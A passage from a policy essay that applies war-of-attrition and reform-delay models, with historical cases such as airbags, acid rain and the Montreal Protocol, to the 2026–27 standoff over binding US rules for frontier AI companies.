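- If Congress waits for a warning, the warning comes first with a probability of 75%. Congress then needs another eight months, as in 1938, and the law another 18. The probability that it arrives in time falls to 58%.
- If warnings are more common, at 10% a month, the probability after waiting is 70%, which is still lower than acting now.

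The rates are invented, and a real law would reduce the danger without removing it. The calculation also leaves out what a government might learn from a warning, which could improve the law. But it holds the danger constant, while the danger from frontier AI probably grows as the models improve. That would make the 26 months after a warning riskier than the months before it, and strengthen the case against waiting.

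A government that cannot agree on a full law can still shorten those 26 months by passing the emergency powers separately, hiring the inspectors and having the rest of the bill ready for a vote. These steps may be easier to agree on than the law itself because they don't require the parties to settle who will bear most of the long-term cost.

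## Does it help when the parties learn more about one another?

A disaster is a visible reason to end a standoff, but in Alesina and Drazen's model a group may also give in after an uneventful year, because it has gradually learned from its rival's refusal to concede that it is the weaker side.

In the earlier 80–20 example, damage ranges from $0.50 to $1.50. A group that suffers $1.00 sees an even chance on the first day that its rival suffers more. Any rival that suffers $1.25 or more would concede within 3.2 years, so if the rival is still holding out after that, the chance has fallen to one in three. If the rival is still holding out after 9.2 years, the chance has fallen to zero, and the group concedes.

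Alesina and colleagues note that Alesina and Drazen found historical cases in which an economic stabilization succeeded a few years after an identical attempt had failed. In such cases, it is hard to tell what caused the reform. If an AI company accepts an inspection rule in 2027 that it rejected in 2026, commentators will probably credit whatever incident came just before, but the company may have concluded that its rivals could wait longer than it could.

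### Does time alone bring a reform closer?

An overdue reform can become less likely to arrive in the coming year the longer it is delayed. The groups that suffer most from the delay concede first, so those still holding out after many years are the ones that can best bear it. In the example, the two groups together concede at a rate of 20% a year at the start, 12% after nine years and 7.5% after 24 years. Alesina and colleagues expect a stabilization to become more likely the longer an economy stays unstable, but only the chance that it has happened by a given date is sure to rise with time.

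International Monetary Fund economists Hamann and Prati (2002) looked for an effect of time in 51 attempts to bring down high inflation in 31 countries, in *Why Do Many Disinflations Fail?* The sample included attempts where inflation had been at least 40% in the two years before, fell by at least a quarter in the year of the attempt, and stayed below its old level the year after (Hamann and Prati 2003, *Beating Inflation*).

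They counted an attempt as a failure if inflation climbed back above three quarters of its old rate within three years. By that test, 17 of the 51 attempts failed. Under a stricter test, in which inflation had to stay at or below the level it reached in the first year, 31 failed. They then estimated how the chance of failure depended on economic shocks from abroad, conditions at the start, political institutions and the government's own policies.

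Attempts to stabilize inflation were more likely to fail in countries with a longer history of high inflation, perhaps because people there had adapted through arrangements such as indexation. Alesina and colleagues accept that explanation, which fits their war of attrition model. Hamann and Prati were more doubtful about the model because they found that polarized governments succeeded more often, possibly because some were national unity governments whose parties had agreed to cooperate.

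Their study is an indirect test of whether waiting leads to reform. Every country in the sample had already brought inflation down for at least a year, so the results show which stabilizations lasted but provide little evidence about how long countries waited before trying. The model also gives no reason to expect the rate of concession to rise. For both reasons, the finding is only limited evidence against the model, but it doesn't support the hope that an old standoff over AI rules is closer to its end than a new one.

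### People who do not know how a reform would affect them

In a war of attrition, each party knows its own costs and is unsure only about the other's. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) studies people who do not know how a reform would affect them.

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty-nine of them are certain to gain 5 each. Of the other 51, two will gain 5 each and 49 will lose 1 each, but none of them knows who the two are. Each of the 51 therefore expects to lose about 0.76, since (2 × 5 − 49 × 1)/51 ≈ −0.76. All 51 vote no and defeat the reform by 51 to 49, although it would leave 51 of the 100 people better off and bring a net gain of 206.

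Waiting does not change the result, because the 51 learn nothing from a year without the reform and will vote no again. If somebody introduced the reform anyway, the two of them who gain from it would find out who they were, and a majority would then vote to keep it. Uncertain voters can also adopt a reform that turns out to hurt most of them, but they then find out and can repeal it. Rejecting a good reform gives them no such information, so Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this kind of uncertainty favours the status quo.

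A trial period does not solve the problem in this example if a simple majority can make the reform permanent. The 51 can foresee that two of them will switch sides once the trial reveals the winners. Each of the 51 still expects to lose, so they vote against the trial as well.

Someone who does not need the opponents' votes has to start the reform. In Fernandez and Rodrik's main cases, authoritarian governments did so. Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s all opened up to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. This later support does not prove that the original opponents misjudged their interests. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment published under the same title as Fernandez and Rodrik's paper, points out that a reform draws people into the activities it rewards, so they may vote to keep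 it even if they would have rejected it with full knowledge beforehand.

Some of this uncertainty is about the AI companies' own futures. A developer does not know whether it will be leading the race when a rule takes effect, and a start-up does not know whether it will grow large enough for the rule to cover it. In the United States, a state can try out a rule without the consent of Congress. Under California's SB 53, the largest developers can find out what it costs to publish safety plans and report incidents, and everyone else can see whether the reports are useful.

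### Twenty years of argument over airbags

The long American dispute over airbags involved both waiting and trying. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set car safety standards. Early standards required seat belts, but few people wore them, so regulators soon considered requiring airbags or belts that fastened themselves. Carmakers instead wanted states to make people wear ordinary belts. Both sides wanted fewer deaths, but they argued largely about whether manufacturers or motorists should bear the burden.

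*Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005) gives a detailed history. Albaum was an executive at a car insurer and a board member of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which campaigned for airbags and supported his study, so he is closer to the supporters of airbags than to their opponents.

The manufacturers controlled the first large experiment in selling airbags. General Motors could build 100,000 cars a year with airbags but sold only 10,243 between 1974 and 1976. The *Wall Street Journal* found that dealers often discouraged buyers, and the company's president later admitted that it "didn't really push" airbags. A study for the government attributed the low sales to the dealers and to customers' doubts, and found no lack of commitment at General Motors. Either way, the sales did not show how many people would buy airbags if a company tried hard to sell them.

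In December 1976 William Coleman, the transportation secretary, said that airbags worked and could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year at a reasonable cost. But he believed that most Americans would reject them, so he asked for a demonstration with half a million cars instead of issuing a binding standard. Ford and General Motors agreed to take part on condition that they could withdraw if the government proposed another standard. The next administration issued a standard in 1977, which released them. The Reagan administration rescinded the standard, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that doing so was arbitrary.

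In July 1984 the new transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a rule requiring manufacturers to start installing automatic protection in September 1986 and include it in every new car from September 1989, unless two thirds of the population lived in states with seat-belt laws (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration [NHTSA], 1984). At the time only 12.5% of occupants wore belts, and only one state required all motorists to do so, according to a later NHTSA account.

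Carmakers lobbied the states for belt laws that would count towards the two thirds. Safety groups and insurers lobbied for belt laws that would not count, such as ones with fines below the required $25. California's law would have been repealed automatically if the federal government had counted it. As many as 27 states had belt laws at one point, but too few of the laws met the federal criteria, and the rule took full effect in 1989.

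Meanwhile, Ford had privately told the Insurance Institute in 1986 that it did not have enough engineers to solve the remaining problems with passenger airbags while also redesigning all its cars in time. This would normally be risky to admit. Ford said it would put driver airbags in large numbers of cars if regulators gave it longer on the passenger side. The Institute's board, including Albaum, believed Ford and supported its request, which NHTSA granted in March 1987. Two leading consumer advocates thought Ford was exaggerating its difficulties.

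In the basic model, a party that reveals its weakness gives its rival a reason to hold out. Ford's admission worked because the insurers also gained from the deal, which would bring airbags into cars sooner. By then the escape clause seemed unlikely to help the carmakers, so Ford had less to lose by being open.

### What the evidence changed

The arguments over the cost of airbags settled little. In 1984 the government estimated that front-seat airbags would cost $320 a car if a manufacturer made a million a year. The manufacturers' estimates were more than twice as high, partly because they assumed much lower production. Each side could defend its figure as long as nobody was making airbags on that scale.

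Buyers' demand mattered more, but it came late. By May 1987, Ford had sold fewer than 1,500 Tempos and Topazes with airbags, its first models to offer them. That month it cut the option's price from $815 to $295. News stories about crash survivors then increased demand. In March 1990, two Chryslers with driver airbags collided head-on in Virginia, and both drivers walked away. Lee Iacocca, who ran Chrysler and had bitterly opposed airbags, had already announced that the company would make them standard. In the 1990 model year, 27% of new cars had a driver airbag.

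The first solid statistics came only in October 1991, when the Insurance Institute reported that driver deaths in frontal crashes were 28% lower in cars with airbags. Two months later Congress made airbags compulsory. The manufacturers objected to the law's timetable and its choice of a particular technology, but not to its aim.

By then, automakers had little to lose by conceding because airbags helped to sell cars. The gap between winning and losing the war of attrition had shrunk, but only after regulation had put enough airbags on the road for buyers to hear about them. Albaum thinks the airbag industry would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s without government support. In Europe, where no rule required airbags, demand rose quickly after the American experience became known.

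Regulators had assumed that airbags alone would cut front-seat deaths by 20% to 40%, but NHTSA later estimated that they cut driver deaths by 14%. The manufacturers' warnings about small children proved correct. Until 1997, passenger airbags probably killed more children under 13 than they saved. So some of the manufacturers' resistance was well founded, even though they also had an interest in delay.

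### What the AI companies have disclosed

Three kinds of private information could change who gives way over AI rules: how much a rule would cost each company, what its unreleased models can do, and how much AI is speeding up its research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, contains some evidence on all three.

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it found early signs that a new model, Astra, might have hacking abilities that it classes as critical under its safety framework, and it moved work on the model into a more secure environment. In the following week, the computing power for training Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved much of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. On these figures,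 the total computing power used in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%.

The restriction therefore left little hardware idle. A legislator could infer that a rule aimed at one dangerous model would cost a company less than its lobbyists suggest, and a company that saw the same figures from a rival might worry less about accepting such a rule. But the figures also suggest that the rule would do little to slow the company's research overall. They do not show how many sales or how much of its lead OpenAI lost through the delay to Astra, which would matter most to it when deciding whether to concede.

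Companies have little reason to publish an estimate that weakens their case, as the carmakers' cost figures suggest. Outsiders could learn more from what happens when a company complies. Anthropic's six-week training delay could provide such evidence if the company reported what it lost.

The finding about Astra shows how much outsiders may not know about unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that a company with a secret lead can keep racing while it talks about restraint. If everyone knew who was ahead, the companies could at least see who would give up the most by slowing down. Evaluators could report that a model had crossed a danger threshold without explaining how to use the ability, though rivals might learn something valuable even from that.

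The disclosures on research speed are the most detailed. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The company announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

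These figures measure activity better than progress. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than they suggest, because computing power and the tasks that people still do will limit it. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Even so, the company wants a law requiring it and its rivals to track their progress publicly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

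### When disclosure makes the standoff longer

News that AI is speeding up research could shorten or lengthen the delay. It makes delay more frightening, because the companies have less time to solve safety problems before the models become much more capable. But it also makes a lead more valuable, because the leader can use its better models to pull further ahead. If, in the two-party game, the news doubles the harm each company suffers from delay but triples the gap between winning and losing, the expected wait rises from three months to four and a half.

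Disclosure can also remove a reason to give in early. If both companies believe that one of them is weaker, that company may concede at once. If an audit then shows that delay hurts both equally, neither has a reason to go first. In the same game, the expected wait rises from zero to three months.

Even expecting new information can lead a party to delay a concession. Alesina and colleagues point out that both sides have a reason to hold out just before an election, because the result may show which of them is stronger. A report with a known publication date can have the same effect.

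Suppose company A looks weaker than its rival and would otherwise concede today, paying 8. If the rival conceded instead, A would pay only 2. A report due in two months has an even chance of showing that the rival is the weaker one and will have to concede. Waiting for the report costs A 2, but an even chance of saving 6 is worth 3, so A waits. The standoff therefore lasts at least two months longer than it would have without the report. If the report were four months away, waiting would cost A 4 and it would concede today.

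The White House task force's report, due around mid-February 2027, could delay agreement. A company or official who might have accepted one of the bills in December has a reason to wait and see whether the report strengthens their position. Nobody has admitted to waiting for that reason, and the holidays and the change of Congress in January would slow the bills in any case.

A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring all the companies to publish the same information on the same early date. No company would then have to reveal a weakness before its rivals did, and there would be less reason to wait for the next report. The companies would also have to use the same measures. OpenAI counts the hours its agents work, while METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, so nobody can tell from the two figures which company is getting the larger speedup from AI.

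## Does one side have to win?

A standoff can continue as long as each side can block the other. Alesina and Drazen noticed that budget repairs usually come just after a political consolidation, when nobody can block one of the sides any longer. That side often puts most of the cost on its opponents.

In the simple two-party game, a party that can no longer win concedes at once, but it also loses its bargaining power because it can no longer block the reform. Its rival no longer has to offer terms that the losing party prefers to permanent deadlock, so it can raise its own share above 8.

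### France, Germany and Britain after the First World War

France came out of the First World War with large deficits, and by the early 1920s it was clear that German reparations would not cover them. In the autumn of 1922 a centrist finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives wanted higher indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, and a less progressive income tax. Socialists wanted a levy on capital and a more progressive income tax. Both sides rejected the proposal, and parliament did nothing for 18 months while inflation rose and speculators attacked the franc.

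A conservative tax bill passed in March 1924 under Prime Minister Raymond Poincaré, but its effect was temporary. The Cartel des Gauches, an alliance of left-wing parties, won the election that spring but could not agree on the capital levy, and the debt problem grew worse. Poincaré returned in 1926 with extraordinary powers and a programme much like his earlier one, and this time it succeeded.

| | How one side gained the upper hand | Who paid |
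|---|---|---|
| France, 1926 | Poincaré's new government received extraordinary powers | Consumers and the lower middle class, while tax rates for the richest fell |
| Germany, 1923 | An enabling act let Gustav Stresemann's government rule by decree | Mainly groups outside the conservative interests that the government wanted to appease |
| Britain, after the war | Conservatives were dominant from the start | Mainly groups outside the Conservatives' traditional base |
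| Italy, 1922–24 | The right consolidated its power | Mainly the working class |

The German act of 1923 was a different law from the one that gave Hitler dictatorial powers ten years later. Stresemann led a coalition of left and right, but by autumn 1923 the far right threatened it more than the socialists did, so its policy leaned right.

Britain adjusted quickly because no rival was strong enough to make waiting worthwhile. In Alesina and Drazen's model, the winners pay a small share of the new taxes. In France they did better than that, because the richest taxpayers received a tax cut.

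Poincaré's second programme resembled his first, so the remedy was already available in 1924, which suggests that politics had been the obstacle. But the franc was collapsing when he returned, so the crisis hypothesis explains 1926 about as well. The Cartel's victory also shows that an election win is not always a consolidation. The French left won again in 1932, but the centre-left Radicals refused to govern with the Socialists, and four years of short-lived governments followed.

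Whether the losers keep resisting may matter more than how many seats the winners hold. *Halting Inflation in Italy and France After World War II* compares two countries that adopted very similar measures but stopped inflation a year apart, Italy at the end of 1947 and France in 1948. It concludes that inflation ended in each country when the left accepted defeat.

Not every stabilization required one side to win. Alesina and Drazen describe Israel's 1985 stabilization as a formal agreement between the sides, and the government had previously rejected many parts of it. The historical cases therefore show that a consolidation is a common way to end a delay, and often an unfair one, but not that it is the only way.

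### Who should pay to stop acid rain

The American dispute over acid rain was less like a war of attrition, because one side lost little by waiting. Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations, many of them in the Midwest, fell as acid hundreds of miles downwind, in the north-eastern states and Canada. Joskow and Schmalensee traced how Congress ended the dispute in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998). Schmalensee had helped prepare and negotiate the government's proposals, so the account is partly an insider's.

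Members of Congress proposed many bills in the 1980s. Most would have placed the cost on a few Midwestern states, so some bills included a national electricity tax to spread it. Western and north-eastern states refused to pay such a tax, while the states that produced high-sulphur coal opposed any new controls. Three men could stop a bill:

- John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the House committee responsible, feared that any change to the Clean Air Act would tighten the limits on car emissions.
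- Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, led the Democrats in the Senate.
- President Reagan opposed environmental regulation in general.

George Bush, who had promised to be "the Environmental President", succeeded Reagan in January 1989. George Mitchell of Maine, a strong supporter of acid-rain controls, replaced Byrd as majority leader. Bush's administration published its plan that summer. After a decade of failed attempts, he signed the Clean Air Act Amendments in November 1990, less than two years after taking office.

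The law limited power stations' emissions to about 9 million tons a year from 2000. It gave utilities tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A utility that could cut emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that could not. The allowances were expected to be worth about $5 billion a year, so members of Congress fought over them, and the rules for dividing them in the first decade of the full programme ran to about 30 provisions.

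The change in leadership seems to explain the law's timing better than sharing the cost does, because bills that spread the cost had already failed while Reagan was president and Byrd led the Senate Democrats. Congress also didn't use allowances to win over the high-sulphur coal states, which tried to stop the law and lost, since those states received fewer allowances than they would have under plausible simpler formulas.

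The sharing probably did more to shape the law and keep it intact. One provision scaled down everybody's allowances to a fixed total, so a senator who won extra allowances for a local utility took them from other utilities and did not add to the pollution. Trading also cut the cost of the law, which mattered to Bush, who threatened to veto a Senate committee's version as too expensive. Mitchell then brought senators and officials together in private, and they reached a deal within about a month.

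New leaders were also only part of the explanation, because Dingell still chaired his committee. The share of Americans who thought environmental standards could not be too high, whatever the cost, also rose from 45% in 1981 to 80% in 1989. The eastern coalfields had fewer voters to defend them, because the number of miners there fell by 43% during the decade.

A veto threat can also help people who want no law at all. Byrd proposed generous aid for miners who lost their jobs, and Bush threatened to veto any bill that contained it. The proposal failed by one vote. Two Republican senators with poor environmental records and no affected miners in their states voted for it, and a third almost did. Joskow and Schmalensee think they were probably hoping to provoke the veto.

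### The price of letting one side decide

Governments differ in how many people can block a decision. *Adjustments in Different Government Systems* (Spolaore, 2004) models groups that disagree about how to respond to a shock. It compares control by a single decision-maker, a requirement that everyone agree, and checks and balances, where one party chooses the policy and the others may veto it. In the model, the single decision-maker acts too often, while the other two systems may fail to act when they should.

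The simple game shows the same pattern. Suppose a reform costs 10, and under either version one group pays 8 and the other pays 2. The table shows the outcomes for different levels of harm to each group without a reform. When that harm is below 2, nobody acts under any system.

| Harm to each group without a reform | Best for the two together | One group decides alone | Both must agree | One group proposes, the other may veto |
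|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | No reform | Reform | No reform | No reform |
| 5 to 8 | Reform | Reform | No reform | No reform |
| Above 8 | Reform | Reform | Reform, after a dispute over who pays 8 | Reform, and the group with the veto pays 8 |

The reform costs the two groups 10 in total, but a group that decides alone pays only 2, so it adopts the reform whenever doing nothing would harm it by more than 2. It acts quickly, but it also acts when the other group loses more from the reform than both groups would have lost without it. The other systems let a group refuse, and a group will not pay 8 to avoid a harm of 7, so those systems miss some worthwhile reforms.

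Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for letting one group decide alone. If the public would also lose 20 without the reform, the reform is worth its cost in every row, but only the group that decides alone always adopts it. An AI accident could do most of its harm to people who have no part in the negotiations, so a rule that passes too easily may be less dangerous than one that never passes. This assumes that the rule works, and a dominant side can also adopt a useless rule quickly.

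The last column applies if a veto is final. In practice, the group with the veto can use it once and wait for a better offer while the other group waits for it to give in, which starts another war of attrition.

### Congress against the president

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, which gives Trump an opposition Congress for the last two years of his term (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Five days later, they had secured at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 254 of the 435 House seats, with some races still undecided (Washington Policy Review 2026, *So, About That Election*). On election night they had seemed on course for as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats.

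From January, Democrats will choose committee chairs, call witnesses and decide which bills reach a vote. Until now, Republican leaders have controlled which bills reach a vote. In September, for example, the Senate blocked Kennedy's bill to require an emergency shutdown mechanism, although he belongs to the majority party (Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

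| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed, if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End debate on a bill in the Senate | 60 | 4 to 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 29 to 36 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 to 13 |

Democrats can probably find six Republican senators to support a popular safety rule, but finding the votes to override a veto is much harder. The election therefore fell short of a consolidation, because it removed one set of people who could block a law but left the president. Alesina and colleagues found that stabilizations were more likely when new governments took office and when one party held the executive and a large majority. Only part of that description fits Washington in 2027.

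Trump could already veto AI safety bills, but he has not yet had to, because the Republican Congress never sent him a binding one. Vetoing a rule that most voters want will be more awkward for him than never being sent one.

The day before the election, Trump said that if he lost Congress he would become "Mr. Veto", and that after "a month or two" the Democrats would stop wasting time and make a deal (Sanders (2026), in *Trump says he'll become ‘Mr. Veto’ if Democrats win midterms*). He was talking about legislation in general, but he described a war of attrition in which he expects the Democrats to concede first.

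The Democrats may not be in a hurry. Every veto gives them something to campaign on in 2028, when they might win the presidency and write the law alone. Suppose a compromise in 2027 is worth 6 to them and their own law is worth 10. If they have an even chance of passing their own law in 2029, and could otherwise still get the compromise, waiting is worth 8 on average. They gain by waiting unless they put the harm from two years without any law at more than 2.

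This argument for waiting depends on the compromise being final. If the Democrats could pass it in 2027 and strengthen it in 2029, they would give up little by accepting it. They would then have good reason to refuse only if it blocked stronger rules later, for instance by pre-empting state laws. Pre-emption is therefore likely to be harder for them to accept than a weak test.

### Could Trump sign a law?

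Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected a law stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass within the first few months of 2027. He thought Trump might sign it, because the election defeat could cost Trump's advisers their influence and AI companies would oppose regulation less openly. Hashim wrote this the morning after the election and accepted that AI had decided few people's votes. Reuters thought a law faced steep odds while Trump remained in office, though it quoted an analyst, Ed Mills, who thought one was much more likely than people expected (AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026)).

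Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. They also worried that spending on AI might not pay off, so the fall is only rough evidence of how likely they thought a law was.

The 1990 law shows that a Republican president and a Democratic Congress can settle a long dispute over regulation. But Bush wanted a law and had sent Congress his own plan. According to a column in Grist, his administration had to push allowance trading through a Congress that at first resisted it. Trump has sent Congress recommendations for displacing state laws, but no plan for binding safety rules.

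Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that must pass every year, a possibility Mills raised. Trump would then have to veto the whole bill to stop the rules. This would work only if he expected to be blamed for the bill's failure. Supporters of pre-emption tried the same method with the defence bill in 2025 and failed.

The winners may also divide, as the Cartel des Gauches did. Chuck Schumer, who is likely to lead the Senate, has named electricity prices as a priority. Trahan wants independent testing and clearer liability, while Casar wants to ban superintelligence. In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The journalist Casey Newton warned them of the years after 2016, when Congress argued about social media but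 never passed meaningful regulation, leaving the job to judges and juries (Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026)).

The election may already have changed the terms on offer. The June draft that Trahan wrote with Obernolte would have displaced state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), but her revised bill would let stronger state laws stand. The revision removes what the White House most wanted from the bargain, so a larger majority in Congress can make a veto more likely.

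Trump could instead settle the matter on his own terms by executive order. Before the election, his officials were studying what he could legally do without Congress, according to Sanders. An order that formalized the White House's vetting would take effect far sooner than a law, but a later president could easily undo it, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025.

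### One dominant company

The companies' dispute could also end if one of them pulled far ahead or bought its rivals. In the example where a rule cost 25 and was worth 10 to each of three parties, a single company with all three businesses would gain 30 from the rule, so it would pay the 25 itself. It would also have no rival to fear if it slowed down.

Consolidation does not make the company care about anyone else's losses. If the rule cost 35, the company would not adopt it, even if the public would gain 1,000. A dominant company could also resist a government more easily. Officials can now learn about each company by comparing it with the others, and they can restrain one without losing access to the best models. They could do neither if there were only one supplier.

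The leading American companies are only months apart, so none is close to being dominant, though AI-assisted research could still give one a large lead. A group of companies could also act as the dominant one. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on tests through the standards body they are planning, and Congress then writes those tests into law, those three companies will have set the rules for Meta, SpaceXAI and every newcomer.

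The terms of regulation would depend heavily on who won. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on who will write the rules in 2027, compares essays that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published on the same day in November. Amodei wants a government agency that could stop a company from training a model if the model's abilities outran its safeguards. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, to be raised as safeguards are shown to work, but they give the government no role in enforcing those limits. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models in September.

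Amodei now prefers this kind of threshold to a cap on the computing power a company may use for research, because it rewards companies for making models safer. That reason is sensible, but the threshold would also favour companies with large safety staffs, such as Anthropic, over rivals that have spent less on safety. Parekh adds that a cap on computing power would hurt chip sales directly, so Nvidia has a stake in the choice.

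### Rules that suit the winner

A winning coalition can write a rule that serves its members better than it serves the rule's stated purpose. Joskow and Schmalensee give an example from 1977, when Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency tightened the standards for new coal-fired power stations. The standards effectively required every new station to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from its smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists got a stricter standard, and producers of high-sulphur coal kept their customers. Fast-growing western states had to pay for scrubbers even though the coal they burned was already fairly low in sulphur.

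Because the standards covered only new stations, utilities had a strong reason to keep old ones running, so the stricter rule may have made the air dirtier. By 1985, 83% of the sulphur dioxide from power stations came from units that did not meet even the 1971 standard for new ones.

An AI law could go wrong in the same way if it required one company's testing method, or if it covered only models whose training began after it took effect. In the second case, companies might keep extending older models to avoid the new tests. A law that set the required result and applied to any model capable enough to be dangerous would give the winner less room to favour itself.

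The winning side also has to consider who will use the powers it creates. Under a bill like SAFE, Democrats would first give emergency powers over AI companies to Trump's commerce secretary, and from 2029 to an unknown successor. Anyone who distrusts the current administration, or fears losing the next election, has a reason to define those powers narrowly and let courts review them.

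## Can a shared burden, a deadline or outside pressure end it sooner?

Two parties that cannot defeat each other may settle sooner if someone changes the terms of their contest. In the simple game, the wait is shorter if there is less difference between winning and losing or if delay hurts each party more. A law can also set a deadline and the outcome that applies if nobody has conceded by then.

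Somebody has to adopt each of these remedies, and a party that can block the reform can often block the remedy too.

### Letting a commission pick the losers

Closing a military base saves money for the whole country, but one district loses the jobs. Members of Congress suspected presidents of using closures to punish opponents, and in 1977 they passed a law requiring long studies before any large closure. Opponents of a closure could challenge the studies in court while they lobbied Congress. According to Schlossberg's *How Congress Cleared the Bases*, the Defense Department failed to close a single major base in the decade before 1988. Several bills to break the deadlock also failed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2004).

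In May 1988 Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, set up a commission to choose which military bases to close. That October Congress passed a law under which Congress and the president had to accept or reject the commission's list as a whole. In December the commission recommended closing 86 installations, and Carlucci accepted the list a week later.

An example shows why voting on the whole list matters. Suppose a country has 100 districts and should close ten bases. Each closure saves 20, shared equally among the districts, and costs the affected district 8.

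- If Congress votes on each base separately, the affected member fights to avoid a loss of 8, while the others would each gain only 0.2. They can spare the base and expect the same favour later, so all ten stay open.
- If Congress votes on the whole list, 90 districts each gain 2 and ten each lose 6.
- Before anyone has written the list, a district with a one-in-ten chance of losing a base expects to gain 1.2, so its member can support creating the commission.

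Uncertainty about who would lose defeated the reform in Fernandez and Rodrik's example. Here it helps, because the average district expects to gain.

Under the 1977 law, bases were protected if Congress did nothing. The commission system reversed this, and closures go ahead unless Congress passes a joint resolution against the entire list within 45 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* explains.

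In January 1990, Carlucci's successor, Dick Cheney, tried to close bases under the old procedure. Critics pointed out that most were in Democratic districts, and Congress did not go along with his list. The House also defeated his proposal for a faster procedure without an independent commission. That November, the same Congress revived the commission for three more rounds. The end of the Cold War made closures easier in the 1990s, but it cannot explain why Congress accepted one procedure and rejected the other within a year.

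The five rounds of base closures had cost $64.5 billion by 2020, about 50% more than the commissions first estimated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025). The Defense Department estimates that they save $12 billion a year, but Congress's auditors doubt that this figure is still valid. Congress has not authorized a round since 2005, although the department asked for one in six successive budgets. Members who expect their own district to lose can refuse to create the commission.

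### Trade threats and compensation

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. A country that restricted CFCs on its own bore the cost but shared the benefit with everyone. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market when American companies and regulators turned against CFCs in spray cans.

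DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted further limits on them for years, but in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the change largely to commercial interest. DuPont expected strict American rules in any case, and its CFCs were no longer very profitable. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, but nobody would buy them while CFCs remained available. DuPont therefore needed a rule that also bound its competitors. In 1987 it still told Congress that there was no crisis "that demands unilateral regulation", according to the critical case study *Du Pont*.

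DuPont said it followed the science. Within a week of seeing strong new evidence of ozone loss in 1988, its managers decided to phase out CFCs. The scientific and commercial explanations may both be right, since the evidence also made stricter regulation more likely. Like DuPont, AI companies prefer rules that bind everyone, but they don't have a safer, more expensive product that a rule would force their customers to buy.

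The treaty that followed, the *Montreal Protocol* (1987), barred members from trading the restricted chemicals, or products containing them, with countries that stayed outside it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that members never had to carry out this threat. It was credible because cutting off trade also stopped production from moving to non-members, which gave members a reason to go through with it.

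The threat was weaker against countries that could make CFCs themselves, such as China and India. The treaty also gave developing countries that used little of them ten extra years to comply, but this did not persuade most of those countries to join. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major users among developing countries to have joined by the time members met to strengthen the treaty. Richer members then agreed to pay for the others' switch to substitutes through a common fund. China joined immediately, and India and Brazil followed in 1992.

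As a side effect of compensation, developing countries could increase production during the extra years and expect the fund to pay for reducing it later. China applied for money to convert a plant making halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The fund's committee eventually refused to support such projects and excluded plants built after August 1995.

Members could also tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote, which bound even those who voted against. A similar rule would suit AI tests, which need frequent updates, because no single company could delay an update. But the ozone problem was easier to solve than most. Barrett points out that the damage to health was large, replacing the chemicals cost relatively little, and their manufacturers were well placed to sell the substitutes.

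### Money that arrives too late

An outsider can also narrow the gap between what the two parties pay by covering part of the cost. If aid covers half of a reform that costs them 8 and 2, they pay 4 and 1. The gap falls from 6 to 3, and the expected wait falls from three months to one and a half.

But suppose the aid will arrive in three months and cover only reforms agreed after that. Conceding today costs 8, while waiting costs 3 in delay and then at most 4, so nobody concedes before the money comes.

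Economists who added foreign aid to Alesina and Drazen's model found that the timing of the aid matters even when a country receives it regardless of reform. Promised aid makes the future bill smaller, which encourages a group to concede, but it also gives the group a reason to wait until the bill has shrunk.

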